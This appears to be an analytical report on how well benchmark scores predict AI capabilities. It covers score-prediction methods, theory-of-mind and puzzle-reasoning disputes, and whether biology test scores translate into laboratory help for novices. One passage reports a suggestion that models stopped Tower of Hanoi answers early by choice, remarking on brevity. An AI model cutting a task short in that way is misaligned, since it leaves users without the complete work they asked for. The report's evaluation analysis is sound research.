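Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two pairs of values because two pairs gave the smallest errors when they hid known scores and tried to recover them. Two pairs also gave the smallest errors, on the converted scale, when they removed the newest 17 models and predicted each from older models and some of its own scores. In small parts of the table with no missing scores, two components accounted for more than 90% of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because one of these parts had 13 benchmarks but only six models, which doesn't leave much room for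 further patterns.

Other collections of scores need more components. Smola found that accounting for 90% of the variation took 2 components for the 57 subjects of a single knowledge test, 6 for tasks that test text-embedding models (which turn text into numbers), and 8 for 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards. The pooled collection is the most similar to the BenchPress table. Smola describes an earlier, smaller BenchPress table as "estimation-limited", meaning that too few models had scores in common to estimate the correlations well. Such a sparse table may not be able to support more than two factors.

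The method nevertheless predicts hidden scores fairly well. Its median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a median error of 4.7 points when Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave it the scores of five similar models without any names. With the names, its median error fell to 3.5 points, but it may have memorized some of the published scores.

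### Predicting newly released models

In those tests, BenchPress could use data from models released after the one whose score it was predicting. An evaluator of a new model can't do that, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a stricter test. They predicted the scores of 27 models released between January and November 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, using only models released before each one. They then gave BenchPress one, five or ten of the new model's own scores, chosen at random.

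With one known score, the median error was 9.20 points. It fell to 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 points with ten. A dispute that depends on a single related test resembles the one-score case, in which the prediction was quite poor.

The last of these figures is too optimistic, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error. For example, Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the table. Revealing ten of them sets ten of its errors to zero, so its median error is the smallest of the other eleven. The distortion is much smaller for models with many scores.

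| Model | Scores in the table | Median error, 1 revealed | 5 revealed | 10 revealed | Automatic zeros with 10 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 13% |

The three models with the most scores had median errors of 4.2 to 5.7 points with ten scores revealed. An evaluator should probably expect an error closer to these on a score that BenchPress really has to predict.

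Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report an error of 3.93 points when BenchPress is given a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks. That figure, too, counts the error on the given benchmarks as zero, and they chose the five using the same table on which they measured the error. They warn against treating the figure as an estimate of how well those five would work on new data.

The way researchers choose their test models can make prediction look even easier. In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) report predicting the scores of held-out models on three collections of tests with "near zero" error. They picked those models at random instead of by release date, so the models used for fitting could include ones that were newer than the held-out models or closely related to them. For one collection, they had only six models to test on. They measure mean squared error on a scale from 0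 to 1, where missing every score by 0.1 gives an error of only 0.01.

### What makes a prediction fail

BenchPress's typical error was about 40 times as large for some models as for others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible explanations for errors and found that eight mattered on both of their measures.

Scores were harder to predict on benchmarks where models differed widely, and easier to predict on benchmarks that many models had taken. Having another benchmark with a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target also helped, and removing all such benchmarks made the predictions worse.

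BenchPress predicted scores more accurately for reasoning models, models with high scores, and models with many known scores. It did worse after Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose pattern of scores closely matched that of the model being predicted. It also did worse on the newest third of the models after learning from the oldest third than after learning from the middle third.

A disputed capability usually lacks most of these advantages. Few models have been tested on it directly, and nobody knows whether any existing benchmark is closely related to it. Smola's invented example includes a benchmark that correlates with no other. No set of other benchmarks could predict a model's score on it, so the only way to learn the score is to run the benchmark. An evaluator who has never seen results for a disputed capability can't be sure that any other benchmark correlates with it.

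Removing the benchmarks in the same subject category as the target made no measurable difference to BenchPress. This fits the estimate from Epoch AI's correlations that a test in the same category adds little once the evaluator knows a model's general level. Subject may still matter, because the experiment covered only 43 benchmarks and could have missed a small effect.

Two benchmarks can also appear related only because of which models were tested. GDPval, which tests professional work, has a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, which tests web research. Only five models had scores on both, and all five were among the strongest available. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the figure to this small, uniform sample and say it doesn't mean that one ability predicts the other.

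Chance alone can produce such figures when a researcher searches many benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated tests will have a correlation stronger than 0.88, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. A researcher who compared a target with 132 unrelated benchmarks, each sharing five models with it, should expect six or seven correlations that strong. The table's median correlation between a benchmark and its closest neighbour is 0.97, but picking the highest of many uncertain figures inflates that median.

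### What a small median error can hide

The median is the middle error, so it would still be 4.6 points if every error in the worst tenth doubled. An evaluator who needs to know how wrong a prediction might be should look at the intervals instead.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculate these by first training a small model to estimate how large the error on each predicted score is likely to be. This estimate, the risk score, depends on conditions such as the number of known results and on how much different prediction methods disagree. They then calibrate it. To make an interval for one group of scores, they take all the other groups and divide each actual error by its risk score. The 90th percentile of these ratios becomes a multiplier:

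90% interval = prediction ± multiplier × risk score

If the multiplier is 3 and a prediction has a risk score of 4.5, the interval extends 13.5 points in each direction. Its total width is 27.0 points, which happens to match the reported width of the 90% intervals. If the prediction is 60%, the score is probably between 46.5% and 73.5%.

Intervals are wider for benchmarks with results from few models. In a separate test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave BenchPress only some of the results on a benchmark. The median width of an 80% interval was 32.3 points with five models' results and 23.0 points with twenty.

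How much this matters depends on the evaluator's threshold. If she regards 50% on some test as a sign of danger, a predicted score of 20% is fairly reassuring even with an interval of 27 points, but if the predicted score is 45%, she will have to run the test.

The 90% figure is also an average over scores like those used for calibration. It doesn't guarantee that the interval will be right 90% of the time for a particular kind of model, and the models people argue about are rarely typical. Suppose 5% of predictions are wrong by more than 20 points, and experts dispute half of these because they have noticed something unusual about the model, but only a tenth of the others. Out of 1,000 predictions, they would dispute 25 of the 50 with large errors and 95 of the other 950. About 21% of the disputed predictions would have large errors, roughly four times the overall rate.

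BenchPress is also worse at identifying the best models than at ranking models overall. On a typical benchmark, it ordered 83.8% of pairs of models correctly, but its predicted top tenth contained only 72.4% of the models that belonged there. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are mostly interested in that top tenth.

### Giving every model the same preparation

A correlation among earlier models may not hold for a new one if its developer trained it more on questions like those in a benchmark.

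Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared model rankings before and after giving every model the same practice. They used 61 openly available models and 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark, they ranked the models as released, then fine-tuned every model on that benchmark's training questions and ranked them again. The fine-tuning produced 1,464 models.

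They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 before the fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put 76% of pairs in the same order on average before the fine-tuning and 88% after it. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, had ranked the models differently from most of the other benchmarks, and its average tau with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

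In a 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that one principal component accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before the fine-tuning and 86% after it. Among Alibaba's Qwen models alone, it accounted for 93%. The component closely tracked the amount of computing power used to train the models. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so we would expect different tests to rank them somewhat similarly. But the same models were tested before and after the fine-tuning, so their range of sizes can't by itself explain the increase.

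This is some of the best evidence for Burnham's "deep" explanation of the general factor, because much of what looked like separate abilities seems to have come from unequal practice. It also suggests caution about BenchPress. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that their second factor may partly reflect how much a model has trained for certain kinds of task, and a developer can change that training from one model to the next.

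The result is much weaker evidence about models as released. Two models may be equally capable of learning virology, but if only one has trained on laboratory protocols, it will probably help a novice more today. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models without fine-tuning remains useful for judging how they perform when released. What a model could learn matters more if its weights are public, and also in Clymer and colleagues' inability argument.

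They also measured how well each model predicted recent text from sources such as Wikipedia, a measure that doesn't depend on any benchmark. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, it gave nearly the same ranking as the benchmarks did after the models were fine-tuned, with an average tau of 0.78. The rankings did not match for instruction-trained models, which include most of the models people use.

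The selection of benchmarks may also have contributed to this result. Each benchmark needed at least 1,000 training examples, and Zhang and colleagues dropped six because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The study therefore can't show whether one factor also dominates for abilities that are hard to train. Even perfect agreement about the order of models would not show whether the best of them had reached a dangerous level.

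### Models stronger than any before them

People argue most about the newest and strongest models, which may be more capable than every model in the data. A method can fit the earlier models almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the next one, because curves that agree over the range of the earlier models can diverge beyond it.

Suppose three earlier models have general abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on some scale, and score 2%, 5% and 12% on a difficult task. A new model has an ability of 5. The evaluator extends the pattern in three ways: with an S-shaped curve that rises to 100%, with a similar curve that levels off at 50% because half of the task needs something the models lack, and with a straight line.

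| Curve | Ability 0 (scored 2%) | Ability 1 (scored 5%) | Ability 2 (scored 12%) | New model, ability 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 100% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 73% |
| Levels off at 50% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 45% |
| Straight line | 1.3% | 6.3% | 11.3% | 26% |

All three are within 1.5 points of every earlier score, but their predictions for the new model range from 26% to 73%. Testing more models with abilities between 0 and 2 would help to choose among the three only if the scores were very precise. Testing one model with an ability of 4 would probably help more.

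Research on a related problem suggests that this difficulty is real. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied how to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to some of the items, and found that predictions were weakest for models beyond the range of the earlier ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* cites their work for the conclusion that predictions are reliable only when the new model performs similarly to those used for fitting. Their result is only indirect evidence about predicting one capability from another. But items from one benchmark usually have more in common than two different capabilities do, so an evaluator has little reason to expect that predicting across capabilities will be easier.

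Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that predicting a much stronger model from weaker ones is outside the purpose of BenchPress, and that Ruan and colleagues' method is better suited to it. That method had a median error of 5.9 points on Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own sparse table, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress, but the test mostly involved filling gaps within the existing range.

Ruan and colleagues successfully predicted GPT-4's results from weaker models, which shows that extrapolating beyond the range of earlier models can work. An evaluator can check whether it has worked for the capability she cares about by fitting her method to the weaker earlier models, predicting the scores of the stronger ones and comparing the predictions with the real scores. If the method fails, she shouldn't trust it with the new model. Even if it passes, she still has to assume that the new model will differ from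 the strongest earlier models in much the same way as those differed from the weaker ones.

### Checking a prediction about a new model

An evaluator who receives a predicted score for a new model can ask:

1. Did the method predict earlier models using only data from before their release, and did the reported error leave out the scores it already knew?
2. How many earlier models took both tests, and does the correlation survive among models of similar age?
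3. Is the new model within the range of the earlier ones? If not, how well did the method predict the strongest earlier models from weaker ones?
4. Has the developer trained the new model for either task in a way that it didn't train the earlier ones?
5. Is the whole 90% interval on one side of the score that would change the decision? If it isn't, someone needs to run the test.

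## Do reasoning and theory-of-mind tests mean the same for models as for people?

Psychologists and teachers wrote many of the tests that evaluators now give to language models. When a child passes a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs, psychologists can infer a good deal about what else she can do, because they have studied how such abilities go together in children. A model may pass the same test for a different reason, such as having the question and its answer in its training data. Research on children is then a poor guide to what else the model can do.

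*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a model's test score supports a claim about new questions of the same kind if the model hasn't trained on the test questions, the questions are a random sample of their kind, and there are enough of them. To make a claim about the ability behind the score, researchers have to state and support further assumptions. Decades of studies provide some of that support for people. For a language model, even the claim about new questions may lack support, because the model may have trained on the test questions.

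Suppose 90% of children who understand false beliefs pass a test, and so do 10% of those who don't. A pass raises the probability that a child has the ability from 50% to 90%. Suppose also that 90% of models with the ability pass, but so do 80% of those without it, because they have read many similar stories. A pass then raises the probability that a model has the ability from 50% to only 53%.

### The false-belief dispute

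Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, know and want. Psychologists often test it with stories in which someone holds a false belief. To answer correctly, a child has to keep what she knows separate from what the character believes.

In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave stories of this kind to several language models. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. When GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, completed a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When the sentence was about what she sees after opening the bag, it gave "popcorn" 100%. Both answers are right. Kosinski concluded that the best models did about as well on such tasks as nine-year-old children.

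In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to the stories and tested the same model in the same way. In one version the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to her believing that the bag contained chocolate.

| Change to the popcorn story | Probability given to "chocolate" | Should Sam believe it is chocolate? |
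|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | Yes |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | No |
| Sam can't read | 98% | No |
| A friend, whom Sam believes, has told her it is popcorn | 97% | No |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | No |

The failures were less uniform than these figures suggest. Ullman also had the model complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. For the transparent bag, it favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, an error Ullman traced to an extra space in the prompt that made "chocolate" the likelier answer. If a stray space can reverse a result, then success or failure on a single story, original or altered, is weak evidence of whether a model has the ability being tested.

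Kosinski had argued that either the standard tests are valid and some models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists may have to abandon tests they have used for decades. He accepted the first option. Ullman replied that a test can be valid for people and still be weak evidence about a machine, because we may consider how each is likely to arrive at its answers. Ullman's position is consistent, since in the invented figures above the same pass is strong evidence for a child and weak evidence for a model.

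He also argued that a few failures should outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is 99%, yet it may have memorised the small products without learning how to multiply.

Later tests covered more than false beliefs. Strachan and colleagues (2024) collected many theory-of-mind tasks from earlier research and found that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony and other non-literal language. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises this work, cautions that GPT-4 had probably seen the earlier tasks in training. It also describes a study of second-order stories, which ask what one character thinks another character believes. Large models such as GPT-4 passed the original version but did not always pass reworded or altered ones.

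A wider set of tests therefore doesn't remove the worry about memorisation if they all come from published research. These results also concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers have since replaced with much stronger models. Ullman expected his findings to become outdated quickly, because a new model would always appear by the time someone had shown that the last one failed. An evaluator can't assume that a 2026 model makes the same mistakes, but she can still test it with Ullman's method, using newly written stories.

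### A missing ability or an added demand

Ullman's multiplication example can also support the other side. Many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong without a pencil, because they would lose track of the intermediate results. The harder question tests memory as well as multiplication. Failing an altered question is good evidence of a missing ability only if the new question demands little that the original didn't.

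In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) investigated why models fail on a story about a transparent container. They made small changes to the story so that each version tested a different explanation. Their results suggest that models often fail because they miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model with this problem could still work out what the character believes once it knows what she has seen.

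Someone who thinks the models lack theory of mind can answer that understanding how what people see affects what they believe is part of theory of mind. Ullman points out that even young children take account of what a person can see. The disagreement is then partly about what counts as theory of mind, a question that more test results won't settle.

Some of the other alterations seem to add very little difficulty. In one of Kosinski's stories, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark must know it is in the box because he put it there, but GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to him thinking it was in the basket. The model seems to have repeated the usual answer to a familiar kind of story. However, Ullman's version also includes a statement that neither man knows what happened in the room while he was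 away, which a hasty reader could take to mean that Mark has lost track of the cat.

People may also read more into a story than it states. A reader who learns that a bag is transparent, and then that Sam reads the label, may wonder why the writer mentions the label. Finding out how often this leads people to a wrong answer would require testing them. Ullman's argument that the changes "shouldn't matter" to anyone with theory of mind is based on common sense and earlier research on children, not on results from people who read the same altered stories.

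The way a model is tested can also affect its result. Ullman followed Kosinski in measuring the probabilities of the next words, so GPT-3.5 had no chance to work through the story before answering. That was a fair way to check Kosinski's claim, but the model might have done better if it could have reasoned first.

### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a model's ability to define a concept is evidence of the disputed ability to use it.

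Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define haikus wrongly and also write bad ones. A teacher therefore needs to ask only a few well-chosen questions, a set that Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone. More precisely, an interpretation of a concept is a rule that sorts every relevant text into valid or invalid. A set of texts is a keystone if everyone who sorts all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation, and if no smaller part of the set would be enough.

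A model has "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it passes the keystone without having the correct interpretation:

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are valid tests for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people can. Keystones would also be valid even if models had misunderstandings that people don't, as long as each one led to a wrong answer somewhere in the keystone.

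The experiment tested whether models that correctly defined a concept could also apply it. It covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. After defining a concept, a model had to recognise examples of it, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

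The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table gives their errors on the other tasks when the definition was right.

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers wrong | Lowest and highest share among the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 | about 28% | 24% and 33% |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% | 23% and 62% |
| Editing a text | 0.40 | 40% | 29% and 52% |

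Mancoridis and colleagues rescaled the first rate so that 1 means guessing, which makes it twice the share of wrong answers. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that models misjudged about 28% of the examples, not 55%.

Even so, a correct definition was almost useless for predicting which concepts a model could use. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can use a concept and a 94.2% chance that it will define the concept correctly. A correct definition can raise the first estimate to at most 53% (50 ÷ 94.2), however closely the two abilities are related. A wrong definition could lower it by much more than 3 percentage points.

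Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent. Each model had to generate either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later classify its own output as one or the other. No model was entirely consistent. GPT-4o's classification conflicted with its earlier output about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

In another test, each model answered a question from a standard benchmark correctly, wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded its own answers. The grades and answers conflicted about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on potemkins, since a model may also wrongly approve its own bad answers. The rate is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every conflict comes from misunderstanding, and some may be slips. In their example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly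 worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected the answer, a mistake that a person who understands family trees could occasionally make.

The most serious objection is that people who can define a concept may also fail to use it. The examples of bias were Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with the experts about whether a stranger's post contains it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyming example is convincing, but a few examples can't show how much of the 28% or 40% people would also get wrong.

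They also accept that giving a correct definition may be too easy a test of understanding. A teacher might want to see a pupil apply the quadratic formula several times before concluding that she understands it. When they also required some correct classifications, models did only modestly better on further questions. But a concept counted as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A model that answers 95% of such questions correctly would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

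### The puzzle dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked a similar question about reasoning. They used puzzles partly because they thought models might have been trained on questions from popular mathematics tests. People scored higher on one American competition in 2025 than in 2024, but models scored lower, as expected if their training data included the 2024 questions. With puzzles, the researchers could also increase the difficulty step by step and check every move by computer.

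In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

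Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, and used OpenAI's o3-mini in some experiments. On easy puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as those with it, or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest ones all the models scored close to zero. Near the difficulty at which their scores collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their length limits. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

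In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, so no model could have scored above zero on those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from a revised version of their paper. They replied that the models they tested mostly failed with only three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

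In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. Gemini had little trouble with a two-person boat, reliably took 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, and was weakest with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. So the failure with three pairs was real for the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, but not all reasoning models of the time shared it.

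The number of moves is also a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. With a four-person boat, one pair can row back and forth, taking another pair across each time. That solves the puzzle for 100 pairs in 197 moves without further planning. Five pairs with a three-person boat need far fewer moves, but hardly any sequence of moves works.

### Output limits and accumulating mistakes

Lawsen's other main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi test made models write out every move, and some stopped early with remarks about keeping the answer short. He instead asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials. He concluded that the models understood the solution and had failed only to type it out.

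The models can't simply have run out of space. The solution for eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the models made illegal moves long before the end of the solution. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at about move 40.

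The program isn't conclusive evidence of understanding either. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce the solution from memory. Shojaee and colleagues gave this as a reason for not letting models use such tools.

A sharp collapse can also occur without any change in how well a model reasons. Lawsen discusses an argument of this kind, although he doubts that it applies to models that can notice and adapt to their own limits. Suppose a model has the same small chance of a mistake on every move and never corrects one. Its chance of finishing the puzzle then depends heavily on the number of disks:

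| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake, 99% accuracy per move | Chance of no mistake, 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model with 99% accuracy on each move would seem to lose the ability between five and eight disks, even though nothing about the model had changed. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks.

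To avoid long answers, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. They reasonably concluded that output limits only partly explained the failures. But their method doesn't rule out accumulating mistakes, because one error at any stage could still end the attempt.

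Giving the models the solution method in the prompt hardly helped, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out a long procedure exactly, whether or not they could have discovered it. Shojaee and colleagues regard careful execution as part of reasoning, and compare a model that uses software to a student who wants a computer to do her integrals in an exam, while Lawsen regards such execution as typing. Which view an evaluator should take depends on the disputed capability. The collapse is direct evidence that those models couldn't run a long procedure without tools or checks, but weak evidence of how well a model would do on a task for which it would normally write a program.

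All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The puzzles are easy to run, so people who disagree about a newer model can run them on that model instead of relying on the older results.

### Stating a theory of capability first

Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should say what they mean by a capability, and how it produces answers, before they infer it from scores. They describe five kinds of theory from research on human testing, which treat a capability as an average score, a position on a scale of ability, a set of separate skills, a network in which some skills depend on others, or a combination of accuracy and speed.

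Jo and Wilson model wording, among other influences on a score, separately from ability and noise. They define ability on a question as the average over all the natural ways of asking it, so the effects of wording cancel by definition. A benchmark normally uses only one wording per question, and the same people often write all of them, so the effects need not cancel across the benchmark. They recommend asking each question in many ways and averaging the scores. But nobody knows the full range of natural wordings, so the average still depends on how the evaluator produces them.

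One study tested seven small, openly available models on eight tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and choosing a rhyme, with 20 versions of each question. Scores on the original wording were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the average over the new versions, by up to 15 percentage points. On questions about causes, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it after rewording. A preliminary test of GPT-4.1 and its smaller version found differences of up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger differences on difficult science questions.

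Jo and Wilson also report that a model's result on a single question varied by 10 to 50 points across wordings. This probably overstates the effect of wording, because they appear to have tried each version only once, with a setting that makes answers partly random. A model that guessed right half the time would vary by 50 points even if wording had no effect.

The choice of theory also changed the conclusions. Jo and Wilson estimated models' social reasoning from the same answers under two theories. The first treated social reasoning as one of several separate skills, so poor film recommendations could only lower the estimate. The second used a network that included knowledge of the world, so the same mistakes could reflect a lack of knowledge, and the estimate was much higher.

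This helps explain the dispute over Ullman's stories. If theory of mind is the average score on such stories, a model that passes 20 and fails one has 95% of the ability. If it is a set of skills that are all necessary, a clear failure on one skill can outweigh the 20 successes. Ullman's view that failures should count for more than averages relies on something like the second definition. Pi and colleagues' finding fits a network in which understanding a scene is a separate skill, so a model may fail a story because it misunderstands the scene.

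Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of these theories is right for language models. Their proposal makes the assumptions explicit, and they suggest checking whether a conclusion holds under other plausible theories. Researchers still need new results to choose between the theories.

### A comparison that would separate the two readings

For the popcorn story, researchers could get such results by giving people and models the same altered questions, along with control questions that test the added demand on its own.

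| Test | If the models lack theory of mind | If the alteration adds a different demand |
|---|---|---|
| People who passed the original story read the altered one | Few fail | Many fail, if the demand is hard for people too |
| Models say what someone can see in a transparent bag of popcorn | Most pass | Most fail |
| Models read the altered story with a sentence saying that Sam sees the popcorn | Most still fail | Most pass |

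The stories should be new, so that no model has trained on them, and people and models should have the same chance to think before answering. Researchers should also include rewordings that leave the correct answer unchanged. If the rewordings cause as many failures as the transparent bag does, the problem is sensitivity to wording in general.

The results from people show how much of a drop to expect from someone who has the ability. If altering the stories lowers people's scores from 95% to 90% but a model's from 95% to 40%, the added difficulty for people explains very little of the model's drop. If people's scores fall to 45%, the model's drop is hardly evidence that it lacks the ability.

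The comparison with people isn't enough by itself, because a task can make demands that are trivial for people but hard for a model, as recognising what is in a transparent bag may be. The control questions are meant to detect such demands, and Pi and colleagues' experiments begin to do this.

The same method would work for the other two disputes. Researchers would need to give Mancoridis and colleagues' tasks to people who have first defined the concepts correctly. For the Tower of Hanoi, they would need to ask people who can explain how to solve the puzzle to write out 255 moves without touching a disk. They would also need a control task in which models copy out an equally long list of moves.

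## Do biology test scores show that a model can help a novice in the laboratory?

In 2025, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in the experts' own specialties. Experiments often go wrong for reasons that a beginner working alone can't identify. If o3 could diagnose a failed experiment better than most specialists, a beginner with o3 seemed likely to get much further in the laboratory than one with only a search engine.

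A model that does well on biology tests can help a novice in the laboratory only if the novice asks a question that brings out the right answer, recognises that it is right, and carries out the work by hand.

### What the biology tests measure

Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), examined how eight developers test their models for biological risk. The most common tests were three published benchmarks.

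| Benchmark | What it asks | Ho and Berg's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Why a complex virology procedure has failed, often with a picture | The most informative of the three, because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find online |
| LAB-Bench | Multiple-choice questions on research tasks, such as reading figures and spotting an error planted in a published procedure | More artificial, and a real attacker could look up the correct procedure |
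| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | Often like a science quiz, perhaps because its designers wanted to help researchers remove such knowledge from models |

By June 2025, models were near the maximum scores on LAB-Bench and WMDP, but not on the VCT. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on VCT questions in their own areas, even with internet access. This is partly because each question has four to ten statements, and the respondent must select all the true ones and none of the false ones.

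Suppose an expert judges 80% of individual statements correctly and a model judges 90% correctly. If the errors are independent, the expert will get 26% of six-statement questions completely right and the model 53%. A model can therefore score twice as high as an expert while being only slightly better at judging each statement.

Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is very hard to interpret. Written tests don't cover manual skill or access to an equipped laboratory, which are the obstacles that sceptics emphasise. Ho and Berg suspected that sceptics overrate manual skill, since expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They still thought that answering the sceptics would probably require trials in a real laboratory.

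### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned their 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. No participant had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers had chosen the models for their scores on the VCT and parts of LAB-Bench, so the trial directly tests what those scores predict. They also used versions without safety filters, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a poor result.

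Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment. The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task but had to find a method and choose the materials themselves.

Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that resembles building a virus from its genetic code. Participants had to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and produce a harmless virus. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the required standard.

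Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

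| Task | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 of 77 (82%) | 59 of 76 (78%) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 of 77 (16%) | 14 of 76 (18%) | 0.752 |
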